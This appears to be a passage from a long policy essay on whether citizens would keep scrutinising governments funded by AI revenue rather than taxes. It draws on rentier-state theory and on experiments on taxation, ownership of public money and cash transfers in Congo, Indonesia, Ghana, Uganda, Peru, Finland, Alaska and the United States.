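Kuwait seems to fit the theory easily. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began sharing oil money with notable families by buying their land at prices that Beblawi says had little to do with its market value. As elsewhere in the Gulf, most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Jill Crystal, whose history of Kuwait Ross draws on, found that oil also made the government less accountable to the merchants.

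Yet Kuwaitis, who paid hardly any tax, elected the most assertive parliament in the Gulf. From 1963 members of the National Assembly could question ministers and vote them out of office. In 2008 the government cancelled a petrochemicals venture worth about $17 billion with the American company Dow, after members attacked it as a waste of public money. Kuwait later had to pay Dow about $2.2 billion for pulling out, so scrutiny didn't always save money.

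Members of Kuwait's parliament argued about oil income as if it were the people's own, though the people had not paid it in taxes. This sense of ownership, the feeling that public money belongs to people like oneself whatever its source, is a motive for scrutiny that the classic theory leaves out. Beblawi observed that officials' use of their posts for private gain was most conspicuous in Saudi Arabia and least apparent in Kuwait. Kuwait's parliament may partly explain this, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

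Kuwaitis kept their motive to watch the government, but their rulers still closed the parliament from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. A ruler who needed the voters' taxes might have hesitated. People can evidently keep scrutinizing a government they don't pay for, but their scrutiny doesn't guarantee accountability when the government doesn't depend on them.

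Norway, by contrast, had been a democracy for decades when companies struck oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. Ross found in 2001 that large discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. These cases suggest that good institutions help protect a country from the effects of easy money, though they may not be enough on their own.

Norwegians still pay substantial taxes on their wages and purchases, while the government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and aims to spend roughly the fund's expected yearly return. Most adults work. Norwegians therefore still have a taxpayer's reason to watch the government and a worker's bargaining power, as well as strong institutions, and nobody can tell from Norway's history how well the institutions would have managed without the other two. A country where few people earned wages couldn't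 copy this arrangement. It could tax purchases, but if people were spending a public payment, the state would only be taking back some of its own money, and they might not feel like taxpayers.

### How far AI resembles oil

The history of oil suggests that ownership matters. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil protected authoritarian governments only after those governments took the profits from foreign companies. A study of five former Soviet states, which Ross reviews, found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Today private companies own the leading AI systems. That might reduce the temptation for ministers, but the fiscal contract could then favour the companies. If people who pay taxes get a say, and five AI companies pay most of the taxes, ministers will listen to those companies, which would scrutinize the government closely on behalf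 of their shareholders.

Beblawi argued that the rent in a rentier state must come from abroad, because rent earned at home depends on a strong productive economy and therefore on a class of people who produce things. With AI, data centres and automated factories could make a country productive while employing hardly anyone. It would then resemble a rentier state even if all the machines were within its borders. Countries without large AI companies would be closer to the original definition, because their income would have to come from taxing foreign suppliers or from transfers. Their voters would have no power over the companies or governments that paid.

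Rentier theory applies only where the government receives the income, and AI may also be harder to tax than oil. Governments could seize oil fields because nobody could move them, whereas an AI company can shift its profits, and some of its computing, to another country. If a state could tax neither AI companies nor wages, it would be short of money and its citizens would have many reasons to complain.

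Rich democracies would start with advantages that most oil states lacked, including working courts, a free press and voters who are used to removing governments. The evidence from Brazil and the smaller effects of oil in richer countries suggest that these advantages would help. But windfalls can damage the institutions meant to manage them, as the Brazilian audits show. They can also change who pays for government. In research that Ross describes, Kevin Morrison found that non-tax income tends to raise social spending in dictatorships and lower taxes on elites in democracies.

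A government that does collect the income still has to choose how to distribute it. The rulers Beblawi described gave out land, jobs and contracts as favours, which they could withhold from critics. Alaska, which also relies largely on oil revenue, pays the same yearly dividend to every eligible resident. Someone who receives money by right can complain about the government without risking that money. If the benefits agency could stop a person's only income at its own discretion, even a claimant who had noticed the misread letters might keep quiet.

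## Do people watch more closely when the money came from them?

Scrutiny can be weak in an oil state because citizens don't care how the government spends its money, or because the government can ignore them. To study citizens' behavior separately, researchers choose at random who has to pay a tax, or who hears that public money came from taxes, and then compare how much each group does to check on the government. Experiments in Congo, Indonesia, Ghana, Uganda and Peru have produced conflicting results.

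### Why paying might make people watch

Most people mind losing something more than missing out on a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. A worker will probably be angrier if a minister wastes $100 of the worker's taxes than if the minister wastes $100 of oil money, because the worker earned the tax money and never had the oil money.

People also learn from a tax demand that their government has records, staff and a budget, because it can find every house in a city and collect money from it. Asking it to mend the road then looks more worthwhile than before.

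Paying could also strengthen people's sense of ownership over public money. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, distinguish this feeling from legal ownership, since an employee may feel that her firm's computer is hers. They argue that people who feel they own public money expect more from it, are more dissatisfied when officials waste it, and get more satisfaction from punishing those officials. In Riker and Ordeshook's formula for voting, this satisfaction would be part of D, because people get it whether or not they change the outcome.

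These explanations lead to different predictions for a state funded by AI revenue. Loss aversion would no longer lead people to watch public money if nobody had paid it in. A published budget could give citizens the information they now get from paying taxes. A sense of ownership might survive if people can feel that money is theirs without having earned it.

### Tax collectors in Kananga

The most realistic test took place in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the surrounding province lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, 40 percent of its revenue. The government turned to a property tax that it had never tried to collect from ordinary households. It sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and left the rest for later, an experiment described in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*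 (Weigel 2020). The collectors registered each owner, wrote a taxpayer number on the house and asked for the tax. Nine in ten owners owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household lived on for a day. Some households in both groups of neighbourhoods had already received a leaflet about the campaign, so any difference between the groups was unlikely to come from hearing about the tax alone.

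Across 356 neighbourhoods, the campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Residents could then attend town hall meetings with officials or drop an anonymous assessment of the provincial government into a box downtown. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in taxed neighbourhoods, a 31 percent increase, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' work and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

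Paying doesn't seem to have caused the increase. Within taxed neighbourhoods, owners who paid were no more likely to take part than owners who didn't, but owners whom the collectors had registered took part more. This counts against explanations based on loss aversion or a sense of ownership from paying, since only people who paid had given anything up.

Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best. People whom the state has asked for money but who haven't yet paid have something to withhold. One resident complained at a meeting that the government did nothing about erosion, and asked, "so why should we pay?" Information probably mattered too. People in taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the government collected more money and lost less of it, and the campaign raised participation more where residents had had little contact with the state. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024),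 in *Public Resources and Accountability*, treat Kananga mainly as evidence for the information explanation. Neither account fits perfectly. Households that collectors visited several times should have received a stronger signal, but they took part no more than households visited once. And some people took part after paying, when they had nothing left to withhold.

Kananga is good evidence about what happens when a state starts taxing people it has barely dealt with before. Only about four in ten people there had heard of the provincial tax ministry. With AI abundance, a state would instead stop taxing the wages of people who have paid for decades, and they might keep watching it for years out of habit. The bargaining result is still a reason to worry, because citizens can't threaten to withhold taxes they no longer owe.

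### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) describes an experiment in Blora, a poor district of Java that was expecting oil revenue. The experiment tried to separate the motive to watch from the information that a tax provides. In the months before a local election, canvassers visited 1,863 adults at home and paid them for their time. The tax group received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and then handed over 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district government. The windfall group received 10,000 and paid no tax, so everyone ended up with the same amount. Using a board that showed the district's income, canvassers then told the tax group that 40 percent of it came from taxes, and the windfall group that 80 percent came from the central government, natural resources and similar sources.

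Half of each group also saw how the district spent its money, including that only about 30 percent went on direct programmes and services for citizens. The other half heard unrelated facts about the district. Canvassers then asked everyone whether they were interested in learning more about the district's spending.

| Share who were interested | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| Without the spending figures | 73% | 77% |
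| With the spending figures | 79% | 85% |

Overall, 81 percent of the tax group were interested, against 76 percent of the windfall group. Everyone could also take a postcard to a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away to say whether they were satisfied with the district government. Paying the tax made no difference to how many people sent one, which was just under four in five in both groups, but it raised the share who used the card to express dissatisfaction by about six percentage points.

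The spending figures raised interest more than the tax did. People who had paid nothing but had seen the figures were at least as interested as people who had paid but hadn't seen them. Alvarado and colleagues say the version published in 2013 found that spending information eliminated the gap between the groups in willingness to monitor and to punish the incumbent. In the thesis, however, the gap in willingness to monitor was four points without the figures and six with them. Both accounts support the more modest conclusion that once people learn officials are spending windfall money badly, they tolerate the bad spending no better than taxpayers do.

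Loomas and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis in Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) with the original data and code. Of eight claims, they reproduced three precisely and four approximately, but couldn't reproduce the eighth even approximately. Rerunning an analysis on the same data can catch errors, but it can't show whether other people would behave in the same way.

The simulated tax cost people about 40 cents, and canvassers asked their questions during the same visit. Of the participants' households, 93 percent had paid some real tax in the previous year, so the people in the "windfall" group were mostly taxpayers who had not been reminded that they paid tax. People who had paid no tax for a generation might react differently.

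### Equal demands in Ghana and Uganda

*On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence in two much larger samples that people guard tax money more closely. Interviewers told thousands of Ghanaians and Ugandans that their government would soon receive a large sum. Everyone in a country heard the same amount, but some were told it would come from taxes on wages and purchases, some from newly discovered oil, and some from foreign aid. Interviewers then invited them to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, to text their member of parliament, and to give part of their interview payment to a watchdog group.

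In Ghana, 52.7 percent of participants signed the petition in their own names, and in Uganda 49.9 percent did. These figures come from *Erratum* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2019), which corrects the team's earlier use of the wrong version of the data. The corrected Ghanaian sample was 3,566 people, and the conclusions didn't change. People were no more willing to act over taxes than over oil or aid. About 500 current and former members of parliament, who heard similar statements, also saw little difference between the sources. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* reports no difference between aid and oil in six experiments in the same two countries.

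The published article, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests that it found no difference because people barely notice the taxes they pay in shop prices and feel strongly that all public money is theirs. The design may also have contributed, because nobody paid anything in these interviews, and hearing a sentence about future taxes is a weak substitute for paying them. People who heard about taxes were also more likely than the others to forget where the money was supposed to come from, though the result was the same among those who remembered.

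Roughly half of the participants did something to check on the money, which matters as well as the lack of a difference. Signing a petition that an interviewer holds out is easy, but under the classic theory of the rentier state, we would expect fewer signatures when the money comes from oil.

### Making oil money feel like one's own

If people can feel that they own oil money, researchers might be able to strengthen that feeling and test whether it leads to more scrutiny. In 2017 de la Cuesta and colleagues tried this in Kampala, Uganda, with a game between a Citizen and a Leader. In the tax version, the Citizen received ten coins and paid five in tax. The experimenters doubled the five and gave the Leader a fund of ten. In the windfall version, the Citizen received five coins and paid no tax, and the Leader's ten coins came from elsewhere. The Leader then kept part of the fund as a "salary"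 and gave the rest to the Citizen, who had chosen in advance the smallest share they would accept. If the Leader gave less, the Citizen lost one coin and the Leader lost four.

Players met a new, anonymous partner each round, so Citizens never gained anything by punishing a mean Leader. They did it anyway, and those who felt more strongly that the fund was theirs demanded more. Paying the tax raised the smallest share Citizens would accept by 0.42 coins out of ten. In separate versions, experimenters told Citizens that five coins of an oil or aid fund represented their share, though Citizens never held those coins. This raised their demands by 0.44 coins for oil and 0.40 for aid, about as much as the tax did. When experimenters said only that oil money belonged to all Ugandans, demands didn't rise.

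The researchers then tested the idea in a national survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Interviewers told people how much oil or aid money the government had received, worked out what an equal share would have been for their village and household, and asked them to plan how they would have spent it. The analysis focused on household heads. The exercise moderately increased their sense of ownership, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but had almost no effect on whether they supported an anti-corruption group, wrote to a national official, or paid for a text message to get information about public spending.

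People with low political efficacy, meaning little belief that they could understand or influence politics, did act somewhat more after the exercise. This result is only suggestive, because it narrowly missed statistical significance and the researchers had predicted a larger effect among people with high efficacy. They suspect that learning how much money the government had received discouraged some people while also making them feel the money was theirs.

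The game shows that people can be as demanding about money they never paid in as about taxes. But punishment in the game cost one coin and always worked, while a Ugandan who writes to an official can't be sure that it will have any effect.

### Taxes that people don't notice

A value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales that shops include in their prices and pass on to the government. Almost everyone in Uganda pays it, while only 7.5 percent of people in a 2018 survey said they paid income tax. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) used another version of the Kampala game to test whether people demand less when they can't see the tax.

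Each Citizen bought a small item, such as soap or rice. Some then paid a 500-shilling tax directly to the government, while others paid an extra 500 shillings for the item as VAT. Experimenters showed some of the VAT payers the tax moving from the shop to the Leader's fund. They mentioned the tax to the rest only once, during training. The buyers who saw the VAT move demanded about 27 shillings more from a fund of 1,000 than those who didn't, and they reported a somewhat stronger sense of ownership and loss. The visible VAT had about the same effect as the direct tax. Even the less visible VAT made people more demanding than a windfall did, so visibility accounts for a fairly small part of taxation's effect in this game.

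Outside the game, people had got used to paying VAT. In the 2018 survey, Ugandans bought soap or phone credit at the normal price and then rated how well off they felt on a ladder from 0 to 20, with 10 as the starting point. Buyers averaged 10.8 when nobody mentioned tax, 9.8 when the interviewer said that the price included some, and 7.6 when they heard the exact amount. Everyone had paid the usual price, so the tax itself can't explain the drop.

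Many people in rich countries already lack the visible tie to the budget that the end of income tax would remove. De la Cuesta and colleagues cite 2019 figures showing that 44 percent of Americans and 43 percent of Britons paid no income tax. They add that people may notice income tax less when employers deduct it from wages, so a payslip may be a weaker reminder than the fiscal contract assumes.

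### Mining money in Peru

Mining revenue in Peru closely parallels AI revenue because half of the income tax that mining companies pay goes to local and regional governments in mining areas. Most people there never paid this money, but officials describe it as compensation for the minerals taken from the residents' land.

In February 2024, Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 1,950 people in four mining districts where local taxes and mining money brought in similar amounts. Interviewers told some people how much the municipality had received from mining, and others how much it had received from local taxes. Some also heard a message meant to increase their sense of ownership, which said either that the mining money compensated "local people like you" or that the tax money came from "villagers like you".

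People who heard about taxes felt slightly more ownership than people who heard about mining money, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra message made no clear difference for mining money. People who heard it along with the information about taxes scored 0.15 points higher than people who had heard nothing about the budget, but that difference could be due to chance. The extra message seemed to work only on people who knew they had paid at least two kinds of tax. Among people who had heard nothing about the budget, 42 percent said they had paid no taxes in the past year.

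The messages had no overall effect on how much accountability people demanded. Alvarado and colleagues then looked only at people who had heard the tax message and said that the money felt like theirs. This group was 0.17 standard deviations more interested in monitoring the municipality. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the subgroup after the experiment, and people who feel that they own public money tend to be keener on monitoring whether or not they have heard a message.

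Even this subgroup was no more likely to take action. Interviewers invited everyone to sign a request for a public meeting where the mayor would have to explain the budget, and about two thirds of those who had heard nothing about the budget were willing to sign. People could also give up a tenth of their interview payment to send the mayor a postcard, and about one in nine of the same group did. Neither share rose clearly with the sense of ownership.

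Surprisingly, postcard senders who had heard the ownership message about taxes asked for more personal or local favours than those who had heard it about mining money. Only 65 people in these two groups sent a postcard, too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that people who feel public money is theirs may want their own share of it more than honest government for everyone.

### Why the results differ

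The results probably conflict partly because people were asked for money in some studies and not in others. In Blora and in the Kampala games, people became more demanding after giving up some of the money they held. In the Ghanaian and Ugandan surveys and in Peru, people only heard where public money came from. In Kananga, people who hadn't paid took part as much as people who had, but collectors had still come to their doors to ask for money.

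The results also depend on what researchers counted as scrutiny. Taxes and a sense of ownership can make people more interested in a budget and more willing to punish a Leader in a game. They have much less effect on acts that take effort and may achieve nothing. The main exception is Kananga. The government there had just asked people for money and was holding meetings where they could respond, so attending may have seemed worthwhile.

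Paying taxes can add little to how closely people watch public money if they already feel it is theirs. In Peru, 46 percent of those who had heard nothing about the budget said it belonged to them to some or a large extent. Ghanaians and Ugandans may have felt similarly about oil and aid.

All of these experiments took place in poor or middle-income countries, where many people distrust the government and few pay income tax. Someone in Germany or the United States who has filed tax returns for thirty years may feel a stronger sense of ownership, or may have stopped noticing the deductions. Except in Kananga, researchers measured what people said or did within minutes or hours, or a day at most. They also asked for small acts. No participant had to follow an agency for a year or compare refusal letters until a pattern appeared, which is the kind of scrutiny that would uncover 2,000 misread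 disability claims.

### If AI revenue replaced income tax

None of these experiments involved AI revenue, so applying their results to it is an inference. Most citizens would probably see taxes on AI companies much like mining money in Peru. They would never have held the money themselves, so they would feel no loss when they heard officials had wasted it. They might still pay VAT, but without noticing it much.

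People might still care how the government spends money that didn't come from their taxes. Ghanaians and Ugandans demanded as much accountability for oil revenue as for taxes, and people in Blora who learned how the district spent its windfall became about as critical as taxpayers. People's beliefs about the money may matter more than whether they paid it in. In the Kampala games, a general statement that oil belonged to everyone had no effect, while a specific personal share had about as much effect as a tax. People might therefore watch the government more closely if they regard a regular payment as their share of AI revenue rather than as charity.

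The bargaining power that comes with a tax would be harder to replace. A resident of Kananga who was angry about erosion could refuse to pay until the government did something. If an AI-run agency wrongly rejected someone's disability claim, that person could be just as angry, and feel just as strongly that the agency was spending their money, but they would have no payment to withhold. They would have to rely on an appeal, a vote or a protest.

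## Does an income without work change who votes?

People who stop paying income tax can still vote, but they may not do so. Poor and unemployed people are usually less likely to vote. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) reports that in the parts of Finland it covers, 63 percent of employed people voted in the 2017 local elections, compared with 36 percent of unemployed people. AI abundance would take away people's jobs but leave them with an income, so it matters whether having a job or having an income leads people to vote.

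Researchers can test how income affects voting with unconditional cash transfers, which are regular payments that do not require people to work, look for work or prove need. If voting takes money, time and confidence, the payments should raise turnout among poor people. If people's view of politics depends on how the state treats them, the conditions on a payment could matter more than the amount. If the theory of the rentier state is right, people who receive unearned money from the government should take less interest in what it does.

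### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

In a large American experiment, two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the official poverty line. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. The results rule out an effect as large as the turnout gap usually seen between people whose incomes differ by that amount. Most of that gap must therefore have other causes, such as schooling or upbringing.

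Norwegian records suggest that there is still a smaller effect. *The causal effect of affluence on voter turnout* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) found that a lottery win in the years just before an election raised a person's chance of voting by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. This is a small share of the turnout gap between richer and poorer Norwegians.

The American researchers looked at more than voting. Their plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, lists petitions, demonstrations, political meetings, and contact with politicians and the media. They also planned to ask whether people worked with neighbours on local problems and how closely they followed national politics. Two quiz questions named the German chancellor and John Roberts, the American chief justice, and asked what office each held.

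Interviews described in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggest why $36,000 over three years changed so little. Almost all recipients said the money had not affected their political participation. People who avoided politics most often said they found it too hostile, had lost faith in it, had no mental energy left for it, or knew too little and had no way to learn more. An income might help with the last two, but it can't make politics less hostile. One recipient had decided that "my personal peace is more important than any of the crap" outside. Another started going to political events, but only after she made a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic.

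### Finland's basic income

In an experiment from January 2017 to December 2018, Finland's social insurance agency paid €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58, chosen at random from those on the minimum unemployment benefit. They could not decline to take part. The payment was about as large as the benefit it replaced, but recipients kept it even if they found a job or stopped looking for one. The comparison group of 173,222 people stayed on the ordinary benefit, which they could lose for failing to follow an agreed plan to find work.

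Local elections were held in April 2017, four months after the payments began. Only some districts kept electronic voting records, so Hirvonen and colleagues could check turnout for just 655 recipients and 53,867 others. Turnout was 35.9 percent without the basic income and 2.9 points higher with it. The plausible range for the average effect is from slightly below zero to about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

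The result is clearer for people who vote occasionally. Hirvonen and colleagues used age, sex, education, income and occupation to predict how likely each person was to vote. Among the middle half, turnout rose by 6.5 points, or by 8.4 with another method of prediction. It didn't rise among the quarter least likely to vote or the quarter most likely. This pattern makes sense if a modest push moves people who are undecided about voting. In the national election of April 2019, after the payments had ended, occasional voters who had received them were still 4.9 points more likely to vote. By 2021 the difference had shrunk to 3.3 points and could have been due to chance.

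More money probably doesn't explain the increase. Recipients who stayed unemployed were hardly better off, because the new payment only replaced the old one. Recipients who found work gained most, since they could keep the €560 on top of their wages. Yet turnout rose by 5.4 points among people who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, and it didn't rise among those who had jobs for that long. This comparison is weak, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and people who find jobs differ from people who don't.

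Extra free time doesn't explain it either. Recipients no longer had to report to the employment office, but 65 percent of them still drew up a job-seeking plan with a caseworker in the first year, compared with 70 percent of non-recipients. The two groups put about the same effort into looking for work.

Hirvonen and colleagues therefore attribute the result to how the state treated recipients. The ordinary benefit requires claimants to accept supervision and keep showing that they deserve it. The political scientist Joe Soss argued in 1999 that people in such programmes learn to see themselves as the government's subordinates and apply this lesson to politics. Lawrence Mead had argued the opposite, that supervision helps draw poor people into civic life. The Finnish result supports Soss's view. A state that pays people without checking up on them shows that it trusts them, and they may trust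 it more in return and feel more willing to take part.

A telephone survey late in the experiment supports this account. Recipients scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on trust in parliament and 0.23 higher on the feeling that they could influence social issues. They also reported less stress and better health. But only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered. After the researchers adjusted for who had answered, recipients who were occasional voters still had clearly more trust in parliament and politicians than occasional voters in the comparison group, but the other differences were no longer clear. The survey also did not ask whether people felt that the state trusted them.

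Finland is an easy place for such an effect to appear, because it registers voters automatically, all its major parties backed the experiment at first, and people on benefits face little stigma. Even so, the average increase in turnout was only about a third of what Gerber and colleagues achieved in Michigan with a letter listing neighbours' voting records.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents for much longer. A 1976 constitutional amendment required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a permanent investment fund. Since 1982 the state has paid out part of the fund's earnings once a year, with an equal share for everyone, including children, who lived there for the whole previous calendar year. In the first two decades the dividend varied between about $300 and $2,000. It usually arrives about a month before the November elections.

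Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared the change in Alaska's turnout after the payments began in 1982 with the change in the rest of the United States. In the first election after they began, turnout rose by 8.3 points more in Alaska than elsewhere. After adjustment for population, income and other conditions, the estimate was 18.2 points. For the whole period to 2000, the estimate was 6.8 points. Loeffler found the largest increases among less educated people, for whom the money mattered most. She suggests that better-off Alaskans also responded to being treated as rightful recipients or, as some put it, shareholders in "Alaska Inc."

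Only one state received the dividend, so anything else that brought Alaskans to the polls from 1982 onwards looks like an effect of the money. In the 1982 election, they also voted on whether to pay for moving the state capital out of Juneau, which could easily have raised turnout. An estimate that more than doubles when the researcher adjusts for other conditions is also hard to rely on. When Loeffler used survey data on individuals, adjusting for conditions in each state reduced the estimated long-run effect from 4.7 points to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero.

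Turnout didn't fall after Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, as it should have if taxation were the main reason people take part in politics. However, the dividend started two years later, and nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, avoid some of these problems by using year-to-year changes in the dividend. They estimate that a cheque 10 percent larger, or about $190, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 points, mainly among young and poor people. That is more than 7 points for an extra $1,000, compared with Loeffler's long-run estimate of 4.3 points across all general elections. An earlier version, *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (2022), reports little sign that the money made it easier to get to the polling station, but survey answers suggest it made people less apathetic.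 Alaska elects a governor only every four years, so the turnout estimate is based on about ten elections in one state.

Another Alaskan study found the opposite effect. In the 1970s the state began a cash payment for older people who had lived there for at least 25 years. Loeffler reports that Paasha Mahdavi found that people accepted for it before the 1976 election were less likely to vote. Mahdavi argues, much as rentier theory does, that recipients put their own consumption ahead of their interest in political outcomes. The sample was small, and long-settled pensioners differ from the young and poor voters who respond most to the dividend.

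The dividend has also changed who is registered to vote. Almost everyone applies for it, but a 2011 state report found that roughly 70,000 eligible people were not registered as voters. In 2016, 64.6 percent of Alaskan voters approved a law that automatically registers eligible applicants unless they opt out, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Voter Registration via the Permanent Fund Dividend Application, Ballot Measure 1*. A state that pays everyone has an up-to-date list of nearly all its adults, which it can use to make voting easier for them, whatever effect the money itself has. Rich Moniak, a retired engineer who wrote about the measure, doubted that it would make anyone more involved in "the daily responsibilities of our democratic processes."

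### When the cheque becomes the election

Jay Hammond, the governor who designed the dividend, wanted Alaskans to guard the fund. He thought that if everyone received a share each year, no politician could raid it without losing votes. This seemed to work for decades, but then the dividend started to crowd out other issues.

Oil prices fell sharply in 2015, and the next year Governor Bill Walker cut Alaska's dividend to $1,022 so that the state could keep funding its services. The usual formula would have given $2,052. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy ran for governor and won, promising to repay the lost money, up to $6,700 a person, without making clear where it would come from. He then vetoed $444 million of state spending, but restored some of it after opponents threatened a vote to remove him. The remaining cuts included $130 million from Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, and $70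 million from the University of Alaska. The dividend he finally approved in 2019 was $1,600.

Robyn Sundlee, who had managed a Democratic legislator's campaign in 2018, told this story in a commentary published by Brown University's Watson Institute. She argues that the dividend turned the race into a vote on the size of the cheque. That overstates the case, since candidates for governor differ on much else. But the legislature sets the dividend, so no governor could keep a central promise of the campaign alone, and a voter could have found this out in a few minutes.

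As Matějka and Tabellini's model would predict, Alaskans watched the size of the dividend closely once a governor's cut put it in dispute, but they apparently paid less attention to the budget behind it. The threat to remove Dunleavy suggests they did notice the budget cuts once these affected ferries, clinics and classrooms.

### Children of the Eastern Cherokee

In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began paying every adult member an unconditional share of the profits, about $4,700 a year. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior Across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) found that the money didn't change whether low-income adults voted in the short run. But children whose families had been poor before the payments were around 9 percentage points more likely to vote as adults.

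Adults' voting habits seem hard to shift, while children's are still forming. Other research on the Cherokee payments links them to more schooling, better mental health, fewer risky habits in adolescence and better relations with parents, all of which could make children more likely to vote as adults. A three-year experiment with adults would miss any such effect. If the effect holds elsewhere, AI abundance could raise turnout a generation later by lifting families out of poverty, though the gain would be smaller where children already grow up in comfort. The Cherokee parents also worked as much after the payments as before, so this evidence doesn't show what happens to children who grow up where nobody has a job.

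### Why the results differ

| Who received the money | Who paid it | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 low-income Americans | Non-profit organisations | None found |
| 2,000 unemployed Finns | The state, in place of a benefit | Up 2.9 points, mostly among occasional voters |
| All Alaskans | The state, from oil earnings | Up 6.8 points to 2000 in state figures, 0.7 in survey data |
| Older, long-settled Alaskans | The state | Down |
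| Adult Eastern Cherokee | The tribe, from casino profits | None among low-income adults in the short run; later up about 9 points among children from poorer families |
| Norwegian lottery winners | The lottery | Up 1.6 to 1.9 points |

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. An effect of about 2 points would fit the Norwegian estimate, lie well within the Finnish margin of error and be much smaller than the effect the American researchers ruled out. If so, money has a slight effect on voting nearly everywhere, and the large Alaskan figures mostly reflect other things that happened there.

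Broockman and colleagues suggest instead that it matters whether the money comes from the government. Government payments have changed people's politics in other studies, while a gift from a charity gives people no reason to think differently about the state. This explanation fits the Finnish results, since the state changed how it treated recipients but gave most of them little extra money. It doesn't fit the older Alaskans, who received government money and voted less. People in the United States also generally have to register before they can vote, so those who become slightly more willing to vote may still not do so.

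Whether the money comes with conditions could matter as much as who pays it. The American participants received theirs without conditions, but it added to whatever they already had. If some of them still had to meet a welfare office's requirements, their dealings with the state stayed the same. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle this, in which a government gives one group more money, frees another from conditions, and does both for a third.

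### Voting more without watching more

People can vote in every election without looking at what the benefits agency does, and the studies in Finland, Alaska, Norway and North Carolina recorded little about how closely people watched their governments. The American study came closest to measuring this by asking about news, meetings and contact with politicians, and it found no change. But someone who can answer its question about the chief justice's job may still not notice that an agency misreads handwritten letters.

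Higher turnout could coincide with less scrutiny. Finnish recipients voted more and trusted parliament more, and people who trust an institution may see less need to check it. The American recipients came to like their state's governor more, although the governor had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that people in a good mood credit whoever is in power. If so, an AI-funded government that kept everyone comfortable would gain support it hadn't earned, much like the Brazilian mayors who won re-election on windfall money.

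An unconditional income would also change what there is to oversee. An agency that pays everyone the same amount doesn't need doctors' letters, so it can't misread 2,000 of them. This removes a source of injustice, but it also removes the refusal letters that give claimants evidence and a reason to complain. Citizens would still need to watch how much the agency pays, where the money comes from and what the government gives up to pay it. Alaskans watched the amount much more closely than the other two.

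### Payments too small to replace a job

None of these payments freed most recipients from work. The Alaskan dividend is worth a few weeks' wages at most. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend left employment unchanged but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The Finnish recipients were already unemployed and mostly kept looking for jobs. The American recipients had more security with $12,000 a year, but people can seldom stop working on that amount, and they knew the money would stop after three years. *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers* notes that people may behave differently when they expect a payment to last. They might vote in large numbers to protect it, as some Alaskans seem to have done, or be afraid to oppose whoever controls it.

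The experiments also gave money mainly to people who seldom vote. AI abundance would also take jobs from accountants, teachers and managers, who now vote most often. They wouldn't be escaping poverty or scrutiny by a welfare office, so the Finnish and Cherokee results are weak evidence of how they would respond. If their jobs help keep them involved in politics, turnout could fall among them while it rose among the poor.

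Finally, the American researchers spread their 1,000 recipients across two states, which they acknowledge kept them from studying how a whole community's attitudes might change. Each recipient still had neighbours and friends who went to work, paid tax and brought home news of what the government was doing. If AI made most work unnecessary, most of those neighbours would no longer go to work.

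## Do people without jobs use their time for civic life?

Someone who stops working a 40-hour week gains about 2,000 hours a year. A small part of that would be enough to read a benefits agency's annual report, compare refusal letters with other claimants and question a local councillor. But people also need things other than time to do this, and many get those things from their jobs.

### What a job takes and what it supplies

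In *Beyond SES*, Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995) asked why people with higher socioeconomic status (SES) are more active in politics. They traced much of the difference to three resources: time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organize. Being interested in politics and being asked to take part also matter.

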